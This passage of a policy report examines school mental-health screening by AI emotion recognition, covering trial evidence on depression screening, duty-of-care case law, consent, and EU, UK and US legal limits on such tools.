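| Team confirmed need for follow-up | 36 | 10 |
| Started treatment | 12 | 5 |

Screening multiplied the odds of starting treatment by 2.1 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 3.1). For every 1,000 students, it identified about 127 more and led about seven more to start treatment, or one extra treatment start for every 18 extra students identified.

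The other 17 were not all false alarms. Across both groups, the school teams did not confirm a need for follow-up in 929 of the 1,226 identified students. In more than 80 per cent of these cases, the schools had recorded a meeting or an outside referral but nothing afterwards, so some of these students may have received treatment. The trial probably also underestimated the effect because 30 per cent of the students assigned to screening were never offered the questionnaire, often because they were absent or their schools were closed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

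The team confirmed that 297 students needed help, but 180 of them did not start a recommended service. For 81 of the 180, the main reason was that the school could not get a parent's permission. Another 61 were already in treatment, and 20 refused. A school that replaced the questionnaire with a camera would still run into refusals and trouble getting permission, and some parents might be even less willing to act on a score that nobody can explain.

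In SHIELD, staff could still refer students in the screened year groups, so the trial tested screening as an addition to their judgement. Under the usual system, staff identified Black students at higher rates than other students, but the rates evened out when everyone was screened. Sekhar and colleagues suggest that screening may reduce racial bias in referrals. Screening also increased the odds of identification about eightfold in girls and fourfold in boys. Staff may overlook more girls, perhaps because girls' distress disrupts lessons less, or girls may report more symptoms.

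An emotion-recognition system could lose these advantages if it made more errors for some groups than for others. It would also lack the PHQ-9's direct question about thoughts of death or self-harm. In SHIELD, any answer above zero to that question went to school staff the same day, whatever the student's total score. A counsellor cannot tell from a general depression score which flagged student is in immediate danger.

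The trial measured whether screened students engaged with treatment, not whether they became less depressed, so a student who attended one session and never returned would count as a success. Its protocol, *Effectiveness of Universal School-Based Screening vs Targeted Screening for Major Depressive Disorder*, calls engagement a "realistic proxy" for completing treatment.

Other trials had mixed results. Sekhar and colleagues cite a smaller trial at four Pennsylvania high schools in which screening also increased access to services. A trial in Californian middle schools found no effect on whether students started treatment, but its students were younger and it counted the highest-scoring fifth of students at each school as positive. *Screening for depression in children and adolescents in primary care*, a systematic review, excluded the Californian trial because the trial reported no mental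 health outcomes. SHIELD's main results don't include mental health outcomes either.

### What official bodies recommend

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, issued its current recommendations on these conditions in 2022. Devitt (2022), in *Anxiety, Depression Screening Recommended for Some Youth*, reports that it recommended screening for anxiety for the first time. Its positions are:

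| Condition | Age | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 12 to 18 | Screen |
| Depression | 11 and under | Insufficient evidence |
| Anxiety | 8 to 18 | Screen |
| Anxiety | Under 8 | Insufficient evidence |
| Suicide risk | All children and adolescents | Insufficient evidence |

"Insufficient evidence" means that the panel could not tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms. It is not advice against screening.

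The panel's membership has since changed. In September 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed eight new members (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). At its November meeting, the panel considered draft recommendations on cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression (AcademyHealth, *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*, 2026). None of these drafts was on screening adolescents for depression or anxiety.

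Viswanathan and colleagues found no study that directly compared health outcomes in screened and unscreened young people, so the panel based its depression recommendation on evidence that questionnaires can identify adolescents with depression and that treatment can help them. In four trials with 471 participants, psychotherapy reduced symptoms by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a normal distribution, the average treated adolescent would have milder symptoms than about 72 per cent of the comparison group.

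This is a useful benefit, but it may not carry over fully to pupils found by screening. Most of the treatment trials recruited people through advertisements, health systems or clinics. Someone who answers an advertisement probably wants help, while a flagged pupil may not think anything is wrong. *Cost-Effectiveness of Universal Routine Depression Screening for Adolescents in Primary Care* calls the evidence for screening adolescents arguably insufficient, in contrast to the strong evidence for adults.

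The case for emotion recognition is even weaker. The panel's recommendation applies to primary care and relies on questionnaires that patients or their carers fill in, so a company that sells cameras to schools cannot cite it as support for its product.

Unproven software is especially unsuitable for screening for suicide risk. The panel's reviewers found only one acceptable study of a screening test for adolescents, with 580 participants. The test detected about 90 per cent of those at risk but also flagged 40 per cent of those not at risk. A school that sent every flagged student for urgent assessment could quickly overwhelm the local service.

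### How long do flagged pupils wait?

False alarms can delay care for the pupils whom a system correctly identifies. Suppose a psychologist assesses ten pupils a week, chosen at random from the 310 whom the voice tool flags. The assessments take 31 weeks, and a pupil with depression waits about 15 weeks on average. If the psychologist had to assess only the 71 pupils with depression, their average wait would be under four weeks, so the 239 false alarms add nearly three months. Pupils who ask for help may also wait longer if they join the same queue.

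Giving pupils a questionnaire first, or starting with those who have the highest scores, would shorten the wait for many depressed pupils. It would also put other depressed pupils last in the queue or leave them out of it, so the counsellor would still need to see anyone who seemed to be in danger.

Published figures on waits after a positive screen are harder to find than figures on accuracy. SHIELD's main results show how many students started treatment, but not how long they waited. *Team-Effectiveness Barriers and Solutions to Depression Screening within a Pediatric Hospital Network* cites research in which limited capacity for follow-up and referrals made clinic screening programmes hard to sustain. According to *Physician Preferences*, fewer than half of American adolescents diagnosed with depression receive the treatment they need. These findings come from programmes that mainly used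 questionnaires and interviews, but a shortage of therapists would equally affect pupils flagged by a camera.

The SHIELD schools were probably better prepared than most, because they had volunteered and believed their teams could handle more referrals. Even so, one school screened 82 students on its first day and then left the trial because of the demands on its staff's time.

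## Who owes a duty of care to a screened minor, and what does it require?

The school carries most of the responsibility for a screened pupil, because it chooses the system, receives the flags and looks after the pupil during the day. Some courts have ruled that school staff must act when they know a pupil intends suicide. A score suggesting depression is much weaker evidence, so a school would probably meet its legal duty by checking a flag within a reasonable time. Ignoring the flag would put both the pupil and the school at risk.

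### The legal duty and the ethical one

In negligence law, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others and, in some relationships, to protect them. The American School Counselor Association's *Suicide* lists four things a claimant has to show: the defendant owed a duty, the defendant breached it, the claimant was injured, and the breach caused the injury.

People also use "duty of care" for a moral responsibility, which is wider than the legal duty. Suppose a counsellor forgets for three weeks to see a boy whom the software has flagged, and he turns out to be well. He has no claim in negligence because he suffered no injury, but the counsellor still failed in her moral responsibility to him.

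### When staff know that a pupil is in danger

*Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), decided by the Supreme Court of Maryland, is an influential American ruling on this duty. Nicole Eisel, aged 13, told friends that she intended to kill herself. According to her father's complaint, some of them told their school counsellor, who told Nicole's counsellor. Both counsellors asked Nicole about it, but she denied it, and they did not tell her parents. Within about a week, on a school holiday, she died in a public park in an apparent murder-suicide pact with another girl.

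The court held that school counsellors must "use reasonable means to attempt to prevent a suicide" once they are on notice of a pupil's suicidal intent. It treated foreseeability as the most important factor. Nicole's denial did not necessarily make her death unforeseeable, since adolescents are more likely to confide in a friend than in a counsellor. The court also weighed the danger against the burden on staff. A phone call to Nicole's father would have been enough, and even a fairly remote chance of a child's death may create a duty.

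The ruling only allowed the case to go to trial. The jury later found the counsellors not liable, according to the American School Counselor Association's *Student Suicide*.

Other states have been less willing to recognise such a duty. Kappan, an education magazine, describes a New Hampshire case in which a boy died at home after his school suspended him. The state's supreme court held that the school had no special duty to prevent his suicide. Delaware's supreme court also found no special relationship between a school and a pupil who died off its premises. But it revived the family's lawsuit because the school had allegedly broken district regulations, Courthouse News reported. A school that writes a rule for handling flags should therefore make sure its staff can follow it.

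Schools in England must have regard to the statutory guidance *Keeping Children Safe in Education*. The 2026 edition, in force since September, has a new procedure for mental health, which Wilson and Murphy (2026) summarise in *KCSiE 2026*. Staff take a safeguarding concern to the school's designated safeguarding lead at once. If a pupil is in immediate danger, they call 999 or go to an emergency department, and for urgent problems short of an emergency, they contact the NHS 111 mental health line. The government's consultation response, *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (Department for Education, 2026), adds that only trained professionals should attempt a diagnosis. If software flags a pupil, the head teacher should therefore not write to his parents that he has depression.

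### Does a flag make harm foreseeable?

Krent, Etchingham and colleagues (2019) argue in *AI Goes to School* that American schools could become liable for ignoring alerts from software that monitors pupils' writing. State law often protects public schools from claims over discretionary decisions, which call for judgement, but gives less protection for ministerial acts, in which staff carry out a fixed instruction. Without software, the decision to warn a parent is usually discretionary. Krent and colleagues think an alert makes it ministerial, because the school has handed the judgement to the software and agreed to act on the result. They advise staff to record their reasons for disregarding any alert.

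This argument works best when the alert includes evidence of a specific danger, such as a message in which a pupil plans her suicide. But if one pupil in ten has depression, a flag from a tool as accurate as Kintsugi's raises the chance that a pupil has it only from 10 to 23 per cent, and a pupil can have depression without intending to die. In *Eisel*, the counsellors allegedly had reports of what Nicole had said, whereas a depression flag alone would probably not put a school on notice of suicidal intent.

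The duty of care could still require some response, because a first check is short. Ten minutes with each of the 310 pupils flagged in a school of 1,000 would take about 52 hours, or nearly nine school days for one counsellor. Nobody could reasonably expect her to finish by the next morning, but a school that had not started after two months would find it hard to justify the screening.

A flag matters more when staff already have reason to worry. If a teacher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a girl is depressed, a flag raises it to about 73 per cent, provided that the tool and the teacher are not relying on the same signs. A counsellor who knew about both the flag and the teacher's concern and did nothing would find that much harder to defend than one who knew only about the flag.

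After a death, people can also easily overestimate how clear a warning was. If the family's lawyer showed the jury one flag, the school's lawyer would point out that it was one of 310.

Even if a school was careless, the family must show that the carelessness caused the harm. The school could argue that treatment might not have begun in time anyway, since most students with a confirmed need in the SHIELD trial did not start a recommended service. That argument would be much weaker if the pupil only needed someone to stay with her that evening.

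Krent and colleagues also expect the software to protect schools from liability. If it had the relevant information but raised no alert, they think a negligence claim should usually fail because the school had adopted a credible safety measure. That seems too generous to a school using a voice tool that misses 29 of every 100 pupils with depression. Having the software would not excuse a school if a friend had told a teacher about a suicide plan, and they accept that schools could still be liable for mishandling warnings that reach staff directly.

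They recommend that schools alert parents in any close case, which makes sense for a suicide threat. Applied to depression scores, the same policy could alarm the families of 239 pupils who do not have depression. The school's legally safest course could therefore be bad for many of its pupils.

### A flag on Friday night

Suppose that Ella, 15, records a voice check-in on a school app at 7 p.m. on a Friday, and the app sends a flag to the counsellor's inbox. On Saturday night, Ella seriously harms herself. Nobody opens the flag until 8.30 on Monday morning.

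If the flag was only a high depression score, the school probably did not breach its duty by waiting until Monday. The closest official standard in England is the Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring*, which covers software that monitors pupils' use of devices. It requires incident reports at least weekly and an immediate report of any high-risk incident. Durbridge (2026) explains in *KCSiE 2026*, a law firm's commentary, that safeguarding leads do not have to be available outside school hours, but schools should arrange cover for activities held then.

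Suppose Ella said in the recording that she planned to kill herself that weekend, and the system transcribed her words. This is a high-risk incident, with evidence as direct as in *Eisel*. The school might argue that it had no notice because nobody had read the message. But it chose to invite pupils to talk about their feelings on a Friday evening, so a court could reasonably ask why nobody was on duty. Durbridge's exception for out-of-hours activities might also apply.

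What the school told parents would matter too. Krent and colleagues cite *Florence v. Goldberg*, a New York case about a road crossing that the police had undertaken to guard. A mother relied on the guard and stopped walking her child across. One day the guard was ill, the police did not tell the school, and the child was injured at the crossing. The court allowed the mother's claim. If Ella's school had advertised round-the-clock monitoring, her parents might have felt able to leave her alone that weekend.

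The timing affects causation. Ella harmed herself on Saturday night, which left a whole day in which someone could have reached her. If she had done so ten minutes after the recording, even a prompt call might have come too late. If the company had promised to telephone the school about severe results and sent only an email, it might share the blame. If the school had given the company an out-of-date phone number, the school would be mainly at fault.

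A school can avoid much of this problem by recording pupils early on school days, when staff are there to respond. It cannot do this with an app that pupils use at home, so the app should show them, before they speak, when someone will listen to the recording and whom to call in an emergency.

### Can a school be at fault for not screening?

Krent and colleagues suggest that schools might one day be negligent for not using monitoring software. They compare it with smoke alarms, which were once expensive and unreliable. In a 1999 Ohio case, the court held that a jury could consider a missing alarm when deciding whether someone had been negligent. Their argument depends on the software proving as effective as its makers claim.

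No trial has shown that emotion recognition improves pupils' health, so a school is unlikely to be negligent just because it declines to buy such a system today.

A school that does not use emotion recognition would still have to act on what its staff notice. The signs that Wilson and Murphy list from the English guidance include marked changes in behaviour, persistent trouble sleeping, withdrawal from friends and loss of interest in favourite activities. Teachers can notice these without a camera, so a school that trains them to do so is not choosing to remain unaware of pupils' problems.

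Krent and colleagues acknowledge that schools have an incentive not to use software, because schools without it learn about fewer dangers and are therefore less likely to be liable for failing to act. A head teacher who had a good questionnaire and enough counsellors but refused to screen for fear of liability would probably be safe in court. The decision would be hard to defend ethically, since questionnaire screening led more students to treatment in SHIELD.

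### What can a clinician rely on?

The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (January 2026) described AI-assisted voice analysis as "not yet ready for use in practice". The article is optimistic about the research, citing the Kintsugi study and a review in which voice measures identified depression with 78 to 96 per cent accuracy. But it says researchers still have to solve technical problems, agree on standards and find out how the tools perform in ordinary use and across different populations.

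This short news article would be useful evidence of the legal standard of care, but it does not set that standard because it is not a clinical guideline. English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have supported what a clinician did, and American courts also give weight to normal professional practice. A psychiatrist who relied on a voice score alone would have to explain why she did something her own professional association considered premature.

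A clinician could reasonably use a flag as a reason to ask a boy about his mood, sleep and safety, because she would then be relying on her own assessment. It would be much harder to justify prescribing an antidepressant because of the flag, or sending a distressed girl home because the software had not flagged her.

School counsellors and head teachers have even less reason to trust the score, since most have no psychiatric training. The association's article covers only voice analysis, but the case for caution is at least as strong for systems that use only the face. The Chongqing study, published later, had much better results, but not with ordinary pupils. A successful test at new schools would be a good reason to reconsider this caution.

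### The company and the public body

The company usually knows the most about its system's errors. It should tell schools how the system performs on adolescents, which pupils its tests left out and how it delivers urgent alerts. A school that received false figures might have a claim under its contract. Pupils have no contract with the company, so they would normally have to sue in negligence or under product liability law.

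In the United States, courts would probably treat the company as an independent contractor, according to Krent and colleagues. The school would then usually not be liable for the company's negligence unless the school had been careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the company. A school that never asked whether anyone had tested the product on teenagers could fall under that exception.

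English law can be stricter on schools. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old pupil injured during a swimming lesson that contractors ran for her school. The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the education authority could have a non-delegable duty, meaning it could be liable for the contractors' negligence. According to the UKSC Blog, such duties are exceptional but fair where people are inherently vulnerable and under a significant degree of control.

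Pupils whom a school sends for screening during lessons fit that description. But mood screening is optional for a school, whereas swimming was part of the curriculum. The duty might therefore not extend to a screening company's mistakes, and a school would be unwise to assume either outcome.

A council or health authority may commission screening without dealing with any pupil directly. In *HXA v Surrey County Council* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered claims that two councils had failed to protect children from abuse at home. Bevan Brittan's *Who holds the duty of care* (2024) explains that, in such cases, the claimant must show that the council had assumed responsibility for protecting the child. LexisNexis' *HXA v Surrey CC* (2024) adds that carrying out normal child protection work is not generally enough, although a council can assume responsibility even without a care order.

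By analogy, an authority that only paid for the software would probably owe individual pupils little in negligence. If it received the flags itself and promised each pupil a call within two days, a court would be more likely to find that it had assumed responsibility. In either case, it has an ethical duty to make sure flagged pupils can get help before it pays to find more of them.

### The Wilson and Jungner criteria

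In a 1968 report for the World Health Organization, Wilson and Jungner set out ten criteria for deciding whether to screen for a disease. Public health bodies still use them, and HealthKnowledge, a teaching resource, reproduces the list. The criteria are not law, but they are a good test of whether a screening programme is responsible.

| Criterion | Face or voice screening for adolescent depression |
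|---|---|
| Important health problem | Met |
| Accepted treatment | Met for depression; psychotherapy helps |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment | Depends on the area; often inadequate |
| Recognisable early stage | Partly met; mild symptoms may pass |
| Suitable test | Not met |
| Test acceptable to the population | Little direct evidence |
| Understanding of how the condition develops | Partly met |
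| Agreed policy on whom to treat | Each programme needs one |
| Costs in proportion to medical spending as a whole | Unknown |
| Continuing process, not a single project | Possible, but repeated tests add false alarms |

The second and third criteria matter most to a flagged pupil. Pedianote's *Wilson and Jungner Criteria for Screening*, a paediatric study guide, concludes that screening is unethical if no intervention improves the outcome. Effective treatment exists for depression, but it doesn't help a pupil who cannot get it. In the English consultation, some respondents worried that the new guidance raised expectations of schools when specialist services were not available.

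A school can work out how many pupils to screen from the time its staff have to follow up. Suppose its counsellor can see five flagged pupils a week, or 190 in a 38-week school year. If the tool flags 31 per cent of pupils, the school should screen no more than about 610 a year, spread over the year. Screening all 1,000 pupils in October would produce far more flags than she could check. Her five appointments a week cover only first conversations, so the limit would be lower if local clinics could not see the pupils she referred.

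### Who can agree to the screening?

A parent or guardian normally gives consent for younger children, but it is good practice to seek the child's own agreement, or assent, too. In England, people aged 16 and 17 can consent to medical treatment themselves. Some younger adolescents can as well, if they meet the test from the House of Lords' decision in *Gillick v. West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and Anr* (1985).

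Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, challenged government guidance that allowed doctors, in exceptional cases, to prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without a parent's knowledge, and lost. Lord Scarman, one of the judges, said parents' right to decide about treatment ends when a child has enough understanding and intelligence to "understand fully what is proposed". He rejected a fixed age limit because children mature gradually. He also said a girl had to understand more than the medical advice, such as the effect on her relationship with her parents and the emotional consequences.

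The MDU's *Gillick competence*, advice from a doctors' defence organisation, says that clinicians must judge competence separately for each child and each decision. The Gillick case was about treatment. Reading a fable to a tablet for screening is not treatment, so the test is only a guide here. Data protection law has its own rules on consent.

Most 14-year-olds can understand that they will be reading aloud, but to make a competent decision about screening, they also need to know that software will be used to look for signs of depression, that most flags may be wrong, who will see the result, and when staff would call home. A counsellor can check a pupil's understanding by asking him to explain this in his own words. A pupil who thinks he is taking a reading test has not agreed to depression screening, even if his parents have signed the form.

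If the parents agree and the pupil refuses, the school should normally accept the refusal. English courts have sometimes overridden a minor's refusal of life-saving treatment, but a voice recording is not life-saving treatment, and a counsellor can still talk to a pupil who causes concern. If the pupil wants to take part and the parents object, the school can offer a conversation with the counsellor without recording anything. Lord Scarman's exceptions to parental consent, which include emergencies and parental neglect, cover urgent care but don't give a school a general reason to bypass parents who object to screening.

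Pupils also need a practical way to refuse screening. A pupil may not feel free to refuse while the whole class is queuing outside the room, so the school could let pupils decline privately beforehand. Where cameras screen pupils in corridors and canteens, no pupil can refuse without avoiding much of the school.

### When protection and privacy conflict

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, supports both protection and privacy. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, and Article 24 recognises a right to health. Article 16 protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. Article 12 requires adults to give a child's views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

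Those who put protection first can point out that a death is final, whereas a counsellor can usually repair a pupil's trust. Nicole Eisel's school made this argument in its guidance to staff, and told them that confidentiality was not an issue if a pupil was contemplating suicide. The court relied on that guidance when it rejected the counsellors' argument about confidentiality. Some pupils also hide their distress so well that they may get no help unless an adult looks for it.

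But privacy can protect pupils too. The guidance that Gillick challenged warned that some under-16s might not seek advice if doctors could not keep it confidential. A pupil who expects the counsellor to ring her mother may also tell the counsellor nothing. Monitoring can also interfere with activities unrelated to safety. AALRR's *Constitutional challenges to AI monitoring systems in public schools* describes an American lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that Gaggle's software flagged and deleted student journalism and artwork.

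How far a school should intrude depends on how strong the evidence is. If a pupil says she plans to kill herself tonight, staff should break her confidence, tell her they are doing so, and call her parents unless the parents are the source of the danger. If staff have only a depression score, the counsellor should talk to her before anyone contacts her parents. Wilson and Murphy note that safeguarding leads in England must now consider whether to inform parents when a child needs mental health support, and this conversation would also help them decide.

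Recording every pupil is harder to justify. In a school of 1,000 where 100 pupils have depression, the other 900 would give up some privacy even though they have no depression to detect. They might reasonably accept this if recording everyone were the only way to find the 100. But a two-question form does about as well as the voice tool without recording anyone, so the school would need a strong reason to choose the recordings.

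## What does the law allow?

As of December 2026, schools in the European Union may not use software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces, voices or bodily signals, and the European Commission applies this ban to software that looks for depression. The United States, the United Kingdom and China have no such national ban. The limits on schools there depend mainly on what the maker claims the product can detect, what data it collects and who has agreed. Illinois and Nevada have added their own limits.

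### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 2 February 2025. It forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system that infers people's emotions in a workplace or educational institution, except for medical or safety reasons. If the Anhui camera company sold its system to a school in Lyon, the company and the school would both break the law, even if every parent signed a consent form.

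The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is weak. The preamble cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, in terms close to those of Barrett and colleagues. The second is that schools and employers have power over the people they would be monitoring.

If weak science were the main reason for the ban, a successful test at new schools would undermine the case for it. Kupiec argues in *Teaching without emotions* that even a perfectly accurate system should stay illegal, because pupils could hardly see or contest what it inferred about them. The structure of the Act supports this view, since it permits a shop to read its customers' faces under conditions, even though the scientific doubts apply just as much there.

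Pingen (2025) puts the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine public bodies, so a state school might pay nothing.

### How narrow is the medical exception?

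The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the fullest official account of the exception. The Commission published the text in February 2025 and formally adopted it that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

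The European Commission wants the exception read narrowly. It defines therapeutic use as the use of a medical device with a CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of stress or well-being does not qualify. In the February text, the Commission adds that a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work or in education "would not be covered by the exception and would remain prohibited".

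On its own, that sentence rules out even a certified depression test in a school. But it directly follows a passage on general monitoring, so the Commission may have meant only such monitoring. Elsewhere, the Commission lists detecting depression as a medical use of emotion recognition and accepts that the technology can help with diagnosis. It does not explain how these statements fit together.

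Even a certificate would not be enough, because the Commission expects each medical or safety use to be necessary and proportionate, with limits on how long it lasts and how many people it covers. It suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand, and the school should ask whether a less intrusive method would work. Screening all 1,000 pupils with the Kintsugi voice tool would probably not count as necessary, because a two-question form does about as well.

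A school might instead argue that it was preventing suicide, since the safety exception covers threats to life and health. Kupiec thinks the exception requires a concrete and real risk. Screening a pupil who had talked about killing herself would meet that requirement, but screening a whole year group would not.

### A webcam, a clinician's tool and an essay scanner

A classroom webcam that scores stress is clearly illegal. The European Commission gives the similar example of eye-tracking software in online exams, which is lawful if it only checks where students are looking, but not if it also detects anxiety. Relabelling the webcam's score "attention" would not make it legal, because the Commission also considers it illegal for a school to infer pupils' interest and attention. The webcam would probably film the teacher too, and the classroom is the teacher's workplace.

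The clinician's tool is harder to judge. Suppose a school psychologist uses a CE-marked depression test on a girl who has come to her for help. This is probably lawful if the certificate covers adolescents, because the psychologist is using a certified device on one patient for a medical purpose. The Commission also says the ban doesn't cover medical practitioners who use emotion recognition during an examination at their workplace, though it doesn't discuss workplaces inside schools. The sentence about depression still leaves a real risk that her use is unlawful. Her legal case would be much weaker if the head teacher asked her to test every 14-year-old in the school.

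Software that scans pupils' essays falls outside the EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools, even if it labels a pupil depressed. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. The Commission does not count the content of a text as biometric. It does count typing patterns as biometric, so the same software would be illegal if it also inferred mood from how a pupil typed.

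Under this distinction, a company that recorded pupils talking could avoid the ban by discarding the recordings and analysing only the transcripts, even though the transcripts reveal more than the recordings do.

The ban also depends on the school's role. A teenager may choose to use an emotion-reading language app at home, but her school cannot require it. The same reasoning would apply to a voice check-in on her phone. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. A European team could therefore probably repeat the Jiangsu study if the school never acted on the scores, though data protection law would still apply.

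### Emotion, mood and intention

*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a commentary from the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish mood from emotion. A company whose model predicts a DASS-21 score could therefore argue that it estimates the symptoms of an illness and does not infer emotion. This argument has some support from the Commission, which says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition.

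The argument is still risky to rely on. The Commission wants "emotion" to be read broadly, and its example about depression would make no sense if depression detection were outside the ban to begin with. The DASS-21 also includes direct questions about feelings, so a model that predicts the answers is partly predicting how a pupil feels.

The Act does not treat physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a company could offer schools a camera that detects only exhaustion. If a school used the exhaustion scores to pick out pupils who might be depressed, it would be making the inference that the company had avoided. Kupiec argues for judging a system by how an institution relies on it in practice, including misuse that the maker could have foreseen.

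The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers both emotions and intentions, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban may not cover intentions, while the Commission, the Dutch data protection authority and Kupiec think it does. The answer would matter for a system said to detect suicidal intent in a pupil's voice. In practice, it would be hard for such a system to infer the intent without also inferring an emotion such as despair.

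The ban's scope may depend even more on the meaning of "biometric data". In the EU's data protection law, the term covers only data that can identify a person. The AI Act's definition leaves out that condition, and the Commission therefore reads the ban broadly. But according to the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in the light of data protection law. If a court adopted the narrower definition, the ban might not cover a system that stored only pauses and changes in pitch, because those measurements don't identify anyone.

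### What Europe allows outside schools

The AI Act allows clinics, and teenagers at home, to use emotion recognition, but it treats these systems as high-risk, which gives their makers and users extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (May 2026) classify, for example, a smartwatch that infers whether its wearer is sad or bored as high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result.

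Even if a regulator accepted that depression is not an emotion, a system that screens for it would probably still be high-risk. The Act also puts in that category any system that uses biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, including their health. The draft gives the example of software that assigns patients to early or advanced stages of a disease based on how they walk. A system that sorted teenagers into "depressed" and "not depressed" by their voices would work in much the same way.

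The duties for high-risk systems address several of the weaknesses in the research. A maker must use data that represent the people and places the system is for, so a company that had tested its tool only on adults would struggle to justify selling it for 14-year-olds. The maker must also consider whether the system could harm people under 18, state its accuracy in the instructions, and design it so that a person can oversee it.

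None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses, including emotion recognition, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. Its stated reasons include delays to the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A certified depression tool may belong to both groups. If so, it goes through the medical-device procedure, but the regulation's wording suggests that the earlier date applies.

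The delay could last much longer for some products. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy a mood-detection system in November 2027 and use it for years without these protections. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The postponement does not affect the ban in schools.

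Since 2 August 2026, clinics, companies and other organisations that use emotion recognition outside schools have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, lists a wearable that infers mood among the systems covered.

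Under medical-device law, software that provides information for diagnosis normally also needs approval from an independent body before it can be sold. That body examines the maker's clinical evidence. The AI Act's duties apply in addition to this review (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*).

### Data protection and the Budapest Bank case

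The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers emotion recognition whether or not the AI Act bans it. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for using AI to detect emotions in voices. The authority found that the bank had breached several GDPR principles and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority stressed that the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately because they were in a subordinate position. Pupils are in a similar position at school.

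The Hungarian authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, so an organisation can break the GDPR even if its recordings do not count as biometric data. A depression score needs stronger protection because it is health data, which an organisation may process only on one of a few special grounds, such as explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, which a school would find hard to show if pupils feared that refusing would make them stand out.

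The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate enough for their purpose. Kupiec thinks emotion recognition can hardly meet this standard, since nobody can check what another person feels. The objection is weaker for depression, which a psychiatrist can assess in an interview. A school could also keep its records accurate by recording a flag as a chance of depression. If it instead wrote "depressed" in the file of every pupil the voice tool flagged, most of the entries would be false.

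### American rules on products, data and surveys

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose a disease, so which rules apply depends largely on the maker's claims. A company that says its tool detects depression would normally need FDA authorisation. Congress exempted general wellness software in 2016, so a company that offers a stress score to help people relax can usually avoid review, even if its tool analyses the same signals. The FDA does not regulate how a school responds to the results.

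The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, amended the rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rules now cover biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and facial templates, that a computer could use to recognise someone. Measurements of mood may not identify anyone, but the rules already covered photographs, videos and audio files of children.

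The act's age limit restricts its usefulness more than this definition does. In a group like the Jiangsu sample, aged 10 to 18, it would protect only the youngest pupils. The Federal Trade Commission lets schools consent on parents' behalf when a company collects data solely for an educational purpose, but it is not clear that depression screening serves one.

Older pupils have some protection under the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, a federal law on school surveys. In programmes funded by the US Department of Education, a school may not require a pupil to take part in a "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals mental or psychological problems unless a parent first agrees in writing. A school district that receives federal education money must notify parents of other surveys about such problems and let them opt their children out.

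Congress wrote these rules with questionnaires in mind, but the words "analysis" and "evaluation" could cover a voice recording. They might also cover a corridor camera, although a court could decide that pupils do not "submit" to something they never notice. Parents cannot easily get a court to settle the question, because they generally cannot sue under the amendment and have to complain to the Department of Education instead.

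### Illinois and Nevada

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) took effect on 1 August 2025. It bars licensed professionals from using AI to "detect emotions or mental states", among other tasks, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). Unlike the EU's ban, this one is not limited to biometric data. A therapist who used AI to look for depression in a teenager's diary or voice would appear to break the law. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000, the National Law Review reports.

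The Illinois act concerns therapy, and its effect on schools is less certain. A school that screened pupils without treating them could argue that it was not providing therapy. A counsellor who holds an education licence but no therapy licence might also fall outside the act.

A separate Illinois law, Public Act 104-0032, requires school districts to offer mental health screening at least once a year to pupils in grades 3 to 12, roughly ages 8 to 18, starting in the 2027–28 school year. Parents can opt out. The requirement is compatible with the state's ban on therapists using AI to detect mental states, because a school can screen with a questionnaire.

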